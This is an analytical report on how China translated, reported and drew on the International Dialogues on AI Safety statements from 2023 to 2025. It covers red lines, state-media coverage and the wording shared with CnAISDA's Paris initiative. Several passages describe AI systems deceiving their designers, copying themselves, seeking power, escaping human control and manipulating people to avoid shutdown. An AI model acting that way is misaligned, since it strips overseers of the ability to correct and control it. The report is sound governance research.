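# How China reported and used the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2025

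## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and what did their first four statements say?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where senior scientists and governance scholars, mainly from China, North America and Europe, discuss the gravest risks of advanced AI and write a joint statement about them. Four people began the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who later founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The first four meetings took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford (October 2023, which the organisers call IDAIS-Oxford), in Beijing (March 2024), in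 Venice (September 2024) and in Shanghai (July 2025). The organisers issued each statement in English and Chinese. A fifth meeting, in London, dealt with AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### Organisers and standing

The non-profit FAR.AI organised the first meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop that meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and is now a separate American non-profit; *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced the completed split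 in May 2025. IDAIS states that the Forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs.

Each later meeting had at least one local partner. In Beijing it was the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute, and in Venice it was the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The Shanghai meeting had two, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. People from the Chinese partners also took part in the dialogues. BAAI's founding chairman, current chairman and director all signed the Beijing statement, and Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute. So when one of these institutions publishes an article about the dialogues, it is reporting on its own people, which is weak evidence of interest elsewhere in China.

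The signatories write as individuals ("we recommend", "we call on states"), and no government is a party to any of the four statements. A few signatories hold public posts, such as an official of Singapore's media and technology regulator who signed in Venice, but they are also listed as individuals. Attendance does not imply agreement, since Tsinghua AIR notes that only some of the more than twenty experts at Ditchley signed. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, labels the Beijing and Venice statements "enacted", which could mislead readers who first find them there, since neither was enacted. The organisers report that scientists presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials, but this does not mean the officials endorsed them.

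### The Ditchley statement (October 2023)

The participants met on 18–20 October, and the organisers released the statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes both language versions. The signatories begin with misuse, writing that existing safety filters are easy to bypass and that frontier systems (the most capable models of the day) may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also warn of a "serious risk" that future systems will escape human control, and conclude that AI may pose an existential risk (one of extinction or permanent, drastic harm) in the coming decades. They add that even aligned systems, which behave as their designers intend, could destabilise or disempower existing institutions.

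Most of the proposed measures are for governments to carry out. The signatories want states to require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. States should also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require independent audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety. The signatories also call for "clear red lines", meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have, but they did not yet specify them. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems will not cross these lines.

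They called on leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

### The Beijing statement (March 2024)

Five months later the signatories filled in the missing list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which its signatories describe as a non-exhaustive start:

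- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
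- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines.

The scope of the lines depends heavily on the qualifiers "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which are open to argument. The first line also permits self-improvement if humans approve it and take part. The deception line covers much less than its name suggests. A model that hides its hacking ability from a safety tester might cross it, but a chatbot that invents a legal case does not. A Chinese author who warns in general terms about deceptive AI is therefore not necessarily drawing on the Beijing text.

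The enforcement proposals go further than those from Ditchley. The signatories want governments to immediately register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. They also want countries to adopt aligned rules, and a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its domestic regulation passes an international audit. The audit is probably the hardest proposal for any government to accept, because it would open every participating state's AI regulation, including China's, to outside inspection. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who might meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories repeat the one-third figure, this time as a single demand on both companies and government funders. They cite the Cold War as a precedent, writing that cooperation between scientists and governments helped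 to avert nuclear catastrophe.

### The Venice statement (September 2024)

The Beijing signatories had sketched an enforcement regime in a few sentences, and the Venice meeting was largely an attempt to work one out. It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), whose title takes up a phrase from Ditchley. A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits all countries, and no country can keep it from another. The Venice signatories linked the phrase to a policy: states should cooperate on AI safety and treat it as separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The English text refers to "catastrophic" risks and does not use the word "existential", which appears in both earlier statements.

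They make three proposals. The first is for emergency preparedness agreements and institutions. Each state would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (agreed danger signs that trigger a response). The authorities would also draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents.

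The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, uses early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the threshold, but developers of models above it would have to submit a high-confidence safety case before deployment. This is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and states could forbid further training or release until outside experts approved the case. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that could shut a model down if someone ran it outside the conditions its safety case covered.

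The remaining proposal is for independent research on safety and verification. The signatories want techniques that let states check developers' claims about their models and, eventually, other states' claims, including declarations of large training runs. Verification matters most between rivals, who have little reason to trust each other. The signatories mention audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips, and ask for methods that protect privacy and security. Global funds would pay for the work. The signatories ask for a "significant fraction" of the world's AI research and development spending, which is vaguer than their earlier demand for one third.

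### The Shanghai statement (July 2025)

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual Shanghai event backed by the central government. It was about deception by AI systems and the possibility that they escape human control. In a sentence of the statement that IDAIS prints in large type, the signatories say that some present systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They support this with examples and case studies.

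Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, notes that the earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future, and takes the new wording as a sign of greater urgency. This reading seems right, although Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement and so is not an independent judge of its importance.

According to IDAIS, the signatories want governments to require safety assurance from developers through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They call on the international community to set verifiable red lines for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also ask for research on "safe-by-design" systems, which are built to be safe from the start rather than made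 safe afterwards. The Beijing or Venice statement had already made similar versions of most of these proposals, but this statement puts more emphasis on verifiability and on evidence that the problem has already arrived.

### The Chinese signatories

Six Chinese participants appear repeatedly in coverage of the dialogues. The table is based on the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

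| Signatory | Post | Ditchley | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and College of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) | Chair professor at Tsinghua, founding dean of AIR | Yes | Yes | Lists differ | Yes |
| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and head of its Institute for AI International Governance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
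| Fu Ying (傅莹) | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, member of the UN's advisory body on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) | Founding chairman of BAAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Zhang Ya-Qin's entry for Venice is uncertain. He helped convene the meeting, and the profiles on IDAIS's main page mark him as a signatory, but the list under the statement does not include his name. The most likely explanation is a clerical error in one of the two places.

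Some signatories came from companies. In Beijing, they included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed in Shanghai, but nobody from Zhipu or ByteDance did. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the four statements. The signatures do not bind the companies to anything in the statements, including the Beijing statement's request for a third of developers' research budgets.

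Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also signed the Shanghai statement. CAICT is a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy, sets standards and evaluates the safety of AI models, so they work closer to Chinese rule-making than the professors do. Their signatures alone don't show whether the statement influenced official documents.

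### Chinese outlets and the word *anquan*

The weight of a Chinese report depends on who published it. Central state media, such as Xinhua, People's Daily, China Daily and China News Service, belong to the Communist Party or the central government, and analysts search them for signs of policy. The party's theory journal has even more authority. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, one analyst uses an essay from the journal as a clue to how the leadership understands human control of AI. Local government sites and city-owned outlets have less authority, and they have local interests. *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, from the Shanghai business outlet Yicai Global, pairs the Shanghai statement with Yao's praise of the city as a place for AI safety governance. Commercial media choose stories for their readers, within the limits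 of censorship, and university sites mostly publicise their own professors.

WeChat, China's main messaging app, hosts public accounts run by anyone from ministries to individual bloggers, so who owns an account matters more than the platform. Tsinghua AIR's report on the Venice dialogue, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), is a reprint from a WeChat account whose name is almost identical to the Chinese name of the Safe AI Forum. The organisers very probably wrote the text, although it looks like a university news item.

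The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is also ambiguous. It means both "safety", from accidents, and "security", from attackers or threats to the state. The translation newsletter ChinAI uses a slash to keep both meanings in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be concerned about data leaks, foreign hackers or a model that escapes human control, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text.

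A Chinese document that names IDAIS is much better evidence of influence than one that only shares a concern with it. A document that closely copies a statement's wording falls somewhere between. Concern about AI safety in China is older than the dialogues. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. IDAIS is also not the only source of proposed red lines. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed some on the main stage of WAIC in 2025, and more than 300 prominent figures backed a separate appeal for them, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, launched during a session of the UN General Assembly.

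## How were the statements translated and reported in China?

The fullest Chinese accounts of the dialogues come from Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang Ya-Qin founded. AIR posted the Ditchley and Venice statements in full, with the Chinese above the English. Press coverage appears much thinner, but the searches for it were limited.

### The Chinese texts

Tsinghua AIR labels its Chinese text of the Venice statement 官方中文翻译, "official Chinese translation", but does not use that label for the Chinese text on its Ditchley page. CHAI also published a Chinese version of the Ditchley statement, so AIR may have reposted the organisers' translation rather than made its own. The table lists the main differences between the Chinese and English versions.

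| Statement | English | Chinese | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | AI "may pose an existential risk" | 将对全人类构成生存性风险 | will pose an existential risk to all humanity |
| Ditchley | "global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | global common interest |
| Ditchley | "destabilize or disempower existing institutions" | 破坏或削弱现有的社会机制 | damage or weaken existing social mechanisms |
| Ditchley | "to regulators' satisfaction" | 以获得监管机构的批准 | in order to obtain regulators' approval |
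| Venice | "global public good" | 全球公共产品 | global public good |
| Venice | "they will arrive imminently" | 它们的到来会更快 | their arrival will be sooner |
| Venice | "Loss of human control or malicious use" | 滥用或失控 | misuse or loss of control |
| Venice | "safety case" | 安全案例, later 安全报告 | safety case, later safety report |
| Venice | "tripwires" | 预警触发点, later 预警机制 | early-warning trigger points, later early-warning mechanisms |

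The word 将 ("will") makes the Ditchley sentence on existential risk firmer than the English, but Chinese readers would not take it as a forecast of extinction, because a risk is only a possibility and the sentence includes "we believe" in both languages. The change to the passage on regulators may matter more. In the English, developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross the red lines, while in the Chinese they "must" (必须) prove this to obtain approval, which sounds like a licensing scheme.

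The Ditchley translation renders "global public good" as "common interest" (共同利益), which conveys that everybody gains, but not that too few may pay. A country benefits from a public good whether or not it has paid for it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. That helps to explain why the signatories ask for public and private investment in the same sentence. The Venice translators used the standard term, 全球公共产品, which appears in AIR's headline.

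The Chinese text of the Venice statement translates "safety case" inconsistently, which could confuse readers. The summary of the proposal uses 高度可信的论证 ("a highly credible argument"), which keeps the idea that developers have to convince others. The detailed section switches to 安全案例, where 案例 normally means an example or a legal case, and then to 安全报告 ("safety report"), which a developer can file without convincing anyone. The inconsistency also makes the idea harder to trace, because a Chinese regulation that requires a "safety report" may or may not draw on the Venice statement.

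The translation of "tripwires" as 预警 creates a similar problem, because 预警 is the ordinary Chinese word for early warning. One People's Daily report from July 2025 uses it for a weather disaster system. Its appearance in a document about AI is therefore weak evidence that the term was borrowed from the Venice statement.

The Chinese version of the Venice statement does not consistently soften the English. The change from "imminently" to "sooner" and the placement of loss of control after misuse could look like deliberate softening, but the sentence does not rank the two dangers in either language. Elsewhere the Chinese is stronger. The English calls testing and assurance before release "not sufficient", while the Chinese calls them "far from sufficient" (远不够充分), although it also adds "current", which leaves room for better tests to be enough. The translators also kept the politically awkward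 proposals, including market access that depends on meeting global standards and methods for checking other states' claims. The wording does not show why the translators made these choices.

The English and Chinese titles differ more than the texts do. The English title of the Beijing statement mentions red lines, as does FAR.AI's news item about the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Chinese title is 北京AI安全国际共识, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus". It doesn't indicate that the statement lists things no AI system should do.

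This is probably a naming habit rather than an attempt to hide the red lines. The Venice statement's Chinese title, "IDAIS Venice Consensus" (AI安全国际对话威尼斯共识), also omits the subject, but its Chinese text mentions red lines (红线) repeatedly. The text credits them to the Beijing meeting, whose statement it calls by a slightly different name, AI安全国际对话北京共识. A search for either Chinese name of the Beijing statement could therefore miss texts that use the other.

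### Reports of the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice meetings

AIR reprinted the whole Ditchley statement, including its references to existential risk, the immediate shutdown of systems that cross a red line, and the one-third spending target. AIR's own short introduction quotes only the statement's opening sentence, on coordinated global action, and then lists eight signatories with their honours. Four of the first five are Chinese, and two of them, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, appear with their AIR titles.

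AIR published two reports on the Venice dialogue, both dated 18 September 2024, and the Chinese one, for domestic readers, is more alarming than the English one. In the Chinese report, which very probably came from the organisers, the scientists warn that misuse or loss of control could have catastrophic consequences for all humanity. They also want an international regime to prevent models capable of causing a global catastrophe. The English report, Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), is much shorter and refers only to "AI risks", without the word "catastrophic" or any mention of loss of control.

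Neither report mentions red lines in its summary of the statement. The Chinese page includes them in the full text below the summary, while the English page only links to the IDAIS website. According to the English report, the scientists presented the statement directly to the policymakers who joined them on the second day, but according to the Chinese report, they were going to submit it to policymakers in several countries. The Chinese report adds that Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part remotely.

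Four Chinese-language web searches found neither a state-media report of the Beijing meeting nor the Chinese text of its statement, though the organisers had issued one. The meeting should have been the easiest for Chinese journalists to cover, since it took place in the capital and a well-known local institute co-hosted it. The nearest thing to coverage is an interview with Xue Lan in China Newsweek, a magazine run by China News Service, on 19 March 2024, eight days after the meeting ended. Concordia AI summarised his remarks on international "bottom lines" for AI without mentioning the dialogue.

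Concordia AI covered the Beijing statement in its English-language newsletter, including all five red lines, the registration of large training runs and the one-third target. It also noted that Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance had not previously expressed major concerns about the risks of frontier AI. The newsletter is written to explain China to foreigners, so this coverage is not evidence that the statement reached the Chinese public.

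The searches found no press reports, but they could easily have missed a short item or one that used another name for the meeting. They were general searches and did not check Xinhua, People's Daily, Science and Technology Daily, Guangming Daily, China Daily, CGTN, Global Times, China News Service, The Paper, Caixin and the Beijing Academy of AI individually. No separate search covered press reports of the Ditchley or Venice meetings, so how the Chinese press treated them remains unknown.

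Tsinghua reported the 2026 London meeting through the same channels. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes a Chinese text marked as official, and Tsinghua University published an English account a week later.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The Shanghai dialogue ended on 25 July 2025, and many of the same people attended WAIC, which opened the next day. The most sought-after was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won the Turing Award in 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He had just signed the Shanghai statement, and this appears to have been his first visit to China. According to Concordia AI, he and Bengio gave keynote speeches in WAIC's main forum, where Yao and Russell also sat on a panel. Reporters could therefore quote signatories at length on the dangers of AI without having heard of the dialogue, so an outlet that quoted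 Hinton that week was not necessarily interested in the statement.

Two articles about his speech do name IDAIS. One is *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), which Yicai published on 28 July. It quotes his comparison of AI to a tiger cub, whose owner must either train it or get rid of it before it grows up. It also quotes his argument that people will not be able to switch off an AI cleverer than they are, because it will manipulate them. As background, it gives his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades.

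Jin and Qian also reported Hinton's suggestion that at least a third of computing resources should go to keeping AI aligned with human intentions. This suggestion resembles the IDAIS spending target, but it concerns computing power rather than research budgets, and they attributed it to Hinton alone. They mentioned the dialogue only in their last sentence, where they wrote that Hinton had taken part and signed the Shanghai Consensus with more than 20 "AI industry experts". They did not report what the signatories had asked for.

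The other article, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, is from TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site. Its sentence about IDAIS is nearly identical to Yicai's and uses the same odd name, "Shanghai Consensus on AI Safety International Dialogue". The two articles probably share a source, or one borrowed from the other, so they should count as roughly one report. TMTPost does not describe the statement's contents either.

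Both articles are in English, as is the Yicai Global report that paired the statement with Yao's praise for Shanghai. None of them shows that the statement reached people who read the news in Chinese, and neither does Concordia AI's newsletter, although it did list the statement's proposals.

#### Hinton's meetings with officials

On 24 July, while the dialogue was still going on, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, a group of 24 senior Communist Party officials. Yao, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft, also attended. The Shanghai Municipal Government's English account, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), describes the guests as experts attending WAIC and does not name IDAIS, although Yao had co-founded the series. In it, Chen calls AI a strategic priority for the city and hopes to steer its development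 in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The guests praise Shanghai's progress and hope for stronger global cooperation. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2025), a weekly summary of city leaders' meetings, repeated the account on 28 July.

The official readout that Concordia AI quotes includes more about safety. In it, Chen refers to "scientific innovation alongside safety governance", and the guests say that progress "must be balanced with safety". The guests' remark is missing from the English account on the city's website. The passages that Concordia AI quotes do not mention IDAIS.

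Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, during the conference. In the readout, which Concordia AI quotes, Long says that China attaches great importance to the development and safety of AI. Hinton says that AI "must remain under human control" and is a promising area for global cooperation. The quoted passages do not mention IDAIS either. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably discussed dangers such as loss of control with both officials, as he did in his public speeches, but it notes that the readouts do not specify which risks came up.

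Hinton's remarks to Long broadly resemble the Shanghai statement, but he has been giving similar warnings since he left Google in 2023, so they don't show that he was speaking for the dialogue. Neither account confirms the organisers' report that scientists presented the Shanghai statement to senior officials.

#### State media at the conference

People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a long report on WAIC by 崔, 沈 and 陈 (2025), *共同推进人工智能发展和治理* ("Jointly advancing AI development and governance"), which the news site Huanqiu carried on 31 July. It quotes Hinton and Yao but does not name IDAIS. Hinton comes across as much milder than in Yicai. He says the challenge is to make AI extraordinarily intelligent yet content to assist people, and that countries should share research on keeping it benign. The report omits his tiger comparison, his extinction estimate and his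 argument that people will not be able to switch AI off. Yao talks about open technology and the gap between countries, whereas in Yicai Global's headline he demanded urgent global control of AI.

The reporters gave safety a section of its own, in which the founding dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government warns that AI agents are creating systemic risks that industry cannot handle alone. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that developers should build safety in throughout rather than add it afterwards. This is close to the call for "safe-by-design" systems in the Shanghai statement, and Zhou's laboratory was one of the dialogue's hosts. But 崔 and colleagues present it as his own idea, and Concordia AI traces his thinking on balancing safety and capability to WAIC 2024, a year before the statement.

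The article ends with the hope that AI will become an "international public good" (国际公共产品). The Venice statement used a very similar phrase, but about AI *safety*, which is a different claim. A government can want to share AI widely with poorer countries without accepting any limit on what AI systems may do.

China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025), published on 30 July, could mislead in a similar way. It covers WAIC in general, including a map of AI laws in different countries and a forum for the BRICS group of emerging economies. But it opens with experts at the conference who "reached a consensus" on working together in AI governance, which sounds like the Shanghai Consensus. The article does not quote Hinton or Yao, or name IDAIS.

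Elsewhere the scientists appeared mainly as distinguished guests. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) counted 12 winners of prestigious honours at the opening. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) led with a photograph of Hinton talking with Zhou. On the technology site ITHome, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025) reported a new set of voluntary commitments by Chinese companies and listed Hinton, Yao and Bengio among the Turing Award winners at a session on safety.

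Two Chinese-language web searches found no report in central state media that names the Shanghai statement, with the same limits as the searches for Beijing. If there was little coverage, competing news from WAIC may be the main reason. The conference had more than 1,500 guests and a speech by the premier. China also used it to propose a world AI cooperation organisation, and the conference issued a global action plan on AI governance. 崔 and colleagues gave these two initiatives far more space than any individual scientist, so a private meeting of a few dozen experts could easily have gone unreported without anyone deciding to suppress it. Competition for space is a less convincing explanation for how People's Daily quoted Hinton, since it reported his views but left out his starkest warnings.

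## Have Chinese officials and official documents taken up the statements?

A single web search found no Chinese official who has named IDAIS in public. In February 2025, however, a network of Chinese institutes set up with government support presented a text that repeats phrases from the Venice statement. In January 2026, the state-affiliated think tank CAICT named the Venice and Shanghai statements in a report. Other official documents share ideas with the statements, but the main shared idea, human control over AI, was in Chinese policy before the dialogues began.

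### The Beijing meeting and official speeches

On 11 March 2024, the second day of the Beijing dialogue, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the organisers' news item, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the red lines and discussed existential risk, and officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The item names one executive, Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, but no official or ministry. Officials would probably be polite to visiting Turing Award winners at a private meeting, so the report is weak evidence of official support unless any of them repeated the enthusiasm in public.

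Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, had an opportunity to take up the statements two weeks later, when he spoke at the China Development Forum on 24 March. Senior officials meet foreign experts and business leaders at the forum. Wu had represented China at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of his speech (2024), he warned that AI might surpass human intelligence in some fields and threaten humanity's common interests, and he urged countries to keep AI under human control at all times.

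Those remarks would fit easily into an IDAIS statement, but the summary mentions neither IDAIS nor red lines. Wu cited the national ethical norms for AI, a new UN resolution and the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi Jinping had announced the previous October. Concordia AI found no new official position in the speech and noted that Wu does not seem to have treated the Bletchley Declaration as a key part of China's position, although China had signed it. His silence about a private statement by scientists is therefore not a sign that he disliked it.

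Zhang Hongjiang, who had signed the Beijing statement, spoke at the same forum and called for preventing AI from crossing certain red lines. The vice minister referred only to Chinese and UN documents.

Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu also credited Xi's initiative with "charting the course" when he addressed the UN Security Council on AI in September 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The quoted readouts of Hinton's meetings with officials in July 2025 do not mention IDAIS either.

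Chinese officials use the phrase "red lines", but the phrase alone is poor evidence that they have the Beijing list in mind. China Daily (2025) reported that senior officials at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 called for "red lines and high lines" for AI. They were talking about limits set by law, and the speakers included a vice minister of justice.

### The initiative presented in Paris

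The closest match in wording comes from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. At its launch on 11 February 2025, during the Paris AI Action Summit, it shared a six-point initiative on international cooperation. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reproduces the initiative in Chinese and English. Three passages in the initiative closely follow the Chinese text of the Venice statement, which Tsinghua AIR had posted five months earlier.

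| Shared Chinese wording | Meaning in the Venice statement | Meaning in the Paris initiative |
|---|---|---|
| 国际社会 … 积极举措表明,即使在 … | The international community's first positive steps show that cooperation on AI safety and governance is achievable despite geopolitical tension | Its current positive steps show that countries still strongly wish to cooperate on AI development and safety governance despite geopolitical tension |
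| 各国陆续设立了 … 推进测评、研究和标准制定工作 | States have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies to advance testing, research and standard-setting | States have set up safety institutes, safety research networks and other bodies to speed up the same three tasks |
| 在风险和红线 … 进一步建立科学共识 | Further scientific consensus on risks and red lines is necessary | Scientists and governments should cooperate to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines |

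The passage on institutes is the strongest evidence of a link between the two texts, because its last 13 characters are identical in both. The three tasks could have come from elsewhere. Singer and colleagues point out that they largely match the functions Britain's institute set out for itself in 2023. But two people describing those tasks independently would probably not choose the same Chinese words in the same order. The drafters also added "safety research networks" to the list of bodies, and China chose that form for its own body.

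The initiative's sentence on geopolitical tension cites "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" as one sign of progress. IDAIS uses the same Chinese word, 共识 ("consensus"), in the titles of its statements, so the phrase may allude to them, but it could also refer to other joint appeals by scientists.

The English and Chinese versions of the initiative differ after the passage on red lines. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning (进行预警) about such systems but does not mention thresholds. A reader of the Chinese version would therefore miss the central idea of the Venice proposal, that stricter checks begin at a set level of capability. The word "existential" cannot have come from the Venice statement, which does not use it.

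The drafters borrowed at least as much from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The Paris text and the initiative both open by calling AI a new area of human development. The Paris text also reuses the initiative's long list of participants, from international organisations to individual citizens, and its clause on terrorists, extremists and transnational organised crime. Shanghai's Development and Reform Commission (2023) posted a copy of the initiative that contains all of this wording.

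The resulting document puts some sentences from the Venice statement into an official Chinese framework. It keeps much of what the signatories said about the problem but little of how they wanted to enforce a solution. It leaves out model registration, safety cases, independent audits and tying market access to safety standards. It encourages countries to spend more on safety research but does not suggest a share. The toughest remaining proposal is that the international community should be able to stop the spread and operation of dangerous models. The document also makes the United Nations the central platform for consultation, whereas the Venice statement does not mention the UN.

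Shared authorship is the most likely explanation for the match. Andrew Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the two institutes that organised the launch. Both men had signed the Venice statement. Xue chaired the event, and Yao told the audience that the international scientific community had reached a consensus, according to the Tsinghua institute's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Somebody at one of the institutes may have reused an existing text. That would still mean signatories had put IDAIS wording into a document from a body that represents China abroad, but it would not show that officials outside their circle had read the Venice statement and decided to adopt it.

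### How official is CnAISDA?

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who also signed the Venice statement, said in Paris that China had set up the network with government support, according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). Xue's institute gives the same account, and MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) calls CnAISDA "semi-governmental". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published five days before the launch, found no clear sign that it was a formal government office, but noted that the state supervises all the member institutions and that some are under ministries.

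Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, consider the claim of government support credible but could not establish which department gave it. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. Consistent with this, ITHome reported that the speakers at CnAISDA's WAIC session in July 2025 included the head of an NDRC centre and Shanghai's executive vice mayor. But a conference speech is weak evidence of sponsorship, and none of these accounts shows whether any ministry approved the Paris text.

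The government may also have supported CnAISDA without planning to apply its proposals at home. Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had dedicated staff or a separate budget, and its website was only in English. They conclude that its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and that the government probably backed it chiefly to gain a place in them.

### The safety frameworks and other official texts

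Documents written for Chinese companies and regulators are a better guide to domestic policy. The most detailed come from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The Venice meeting had ended the day before, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, so the Venice statement cannot have shaped the framework, though the earlier Ditchley and Beijing statements could have.

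TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) does not name IDAIS, but its list of risks includes clear equivalents of four of the five Beijing red lines, all except the one on deceiving designers and regulators. It warns that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. It also warns that AI could help non-experts design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, or automate cyberattacks. The framework also calls for registration of AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", which is close to what the signatories had proposed in Beijing.

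Even so, the documents share ideas rather than wording. TC260 lists these dangers as risks to manage and does not call for a ban on systems capable of them. It also lists the possibility that AI becomes self-aware, which is not on the Beijing list. The registration proposal also has a plausible domestic source. On 16 March 2024, five days after the Beijing meeting, a group of Chinese legal scholars presented a draft AI law that would require registration of foundation models above a certain scale. The draft had 96 articles, so they had almost certainly begun it before the meeting.

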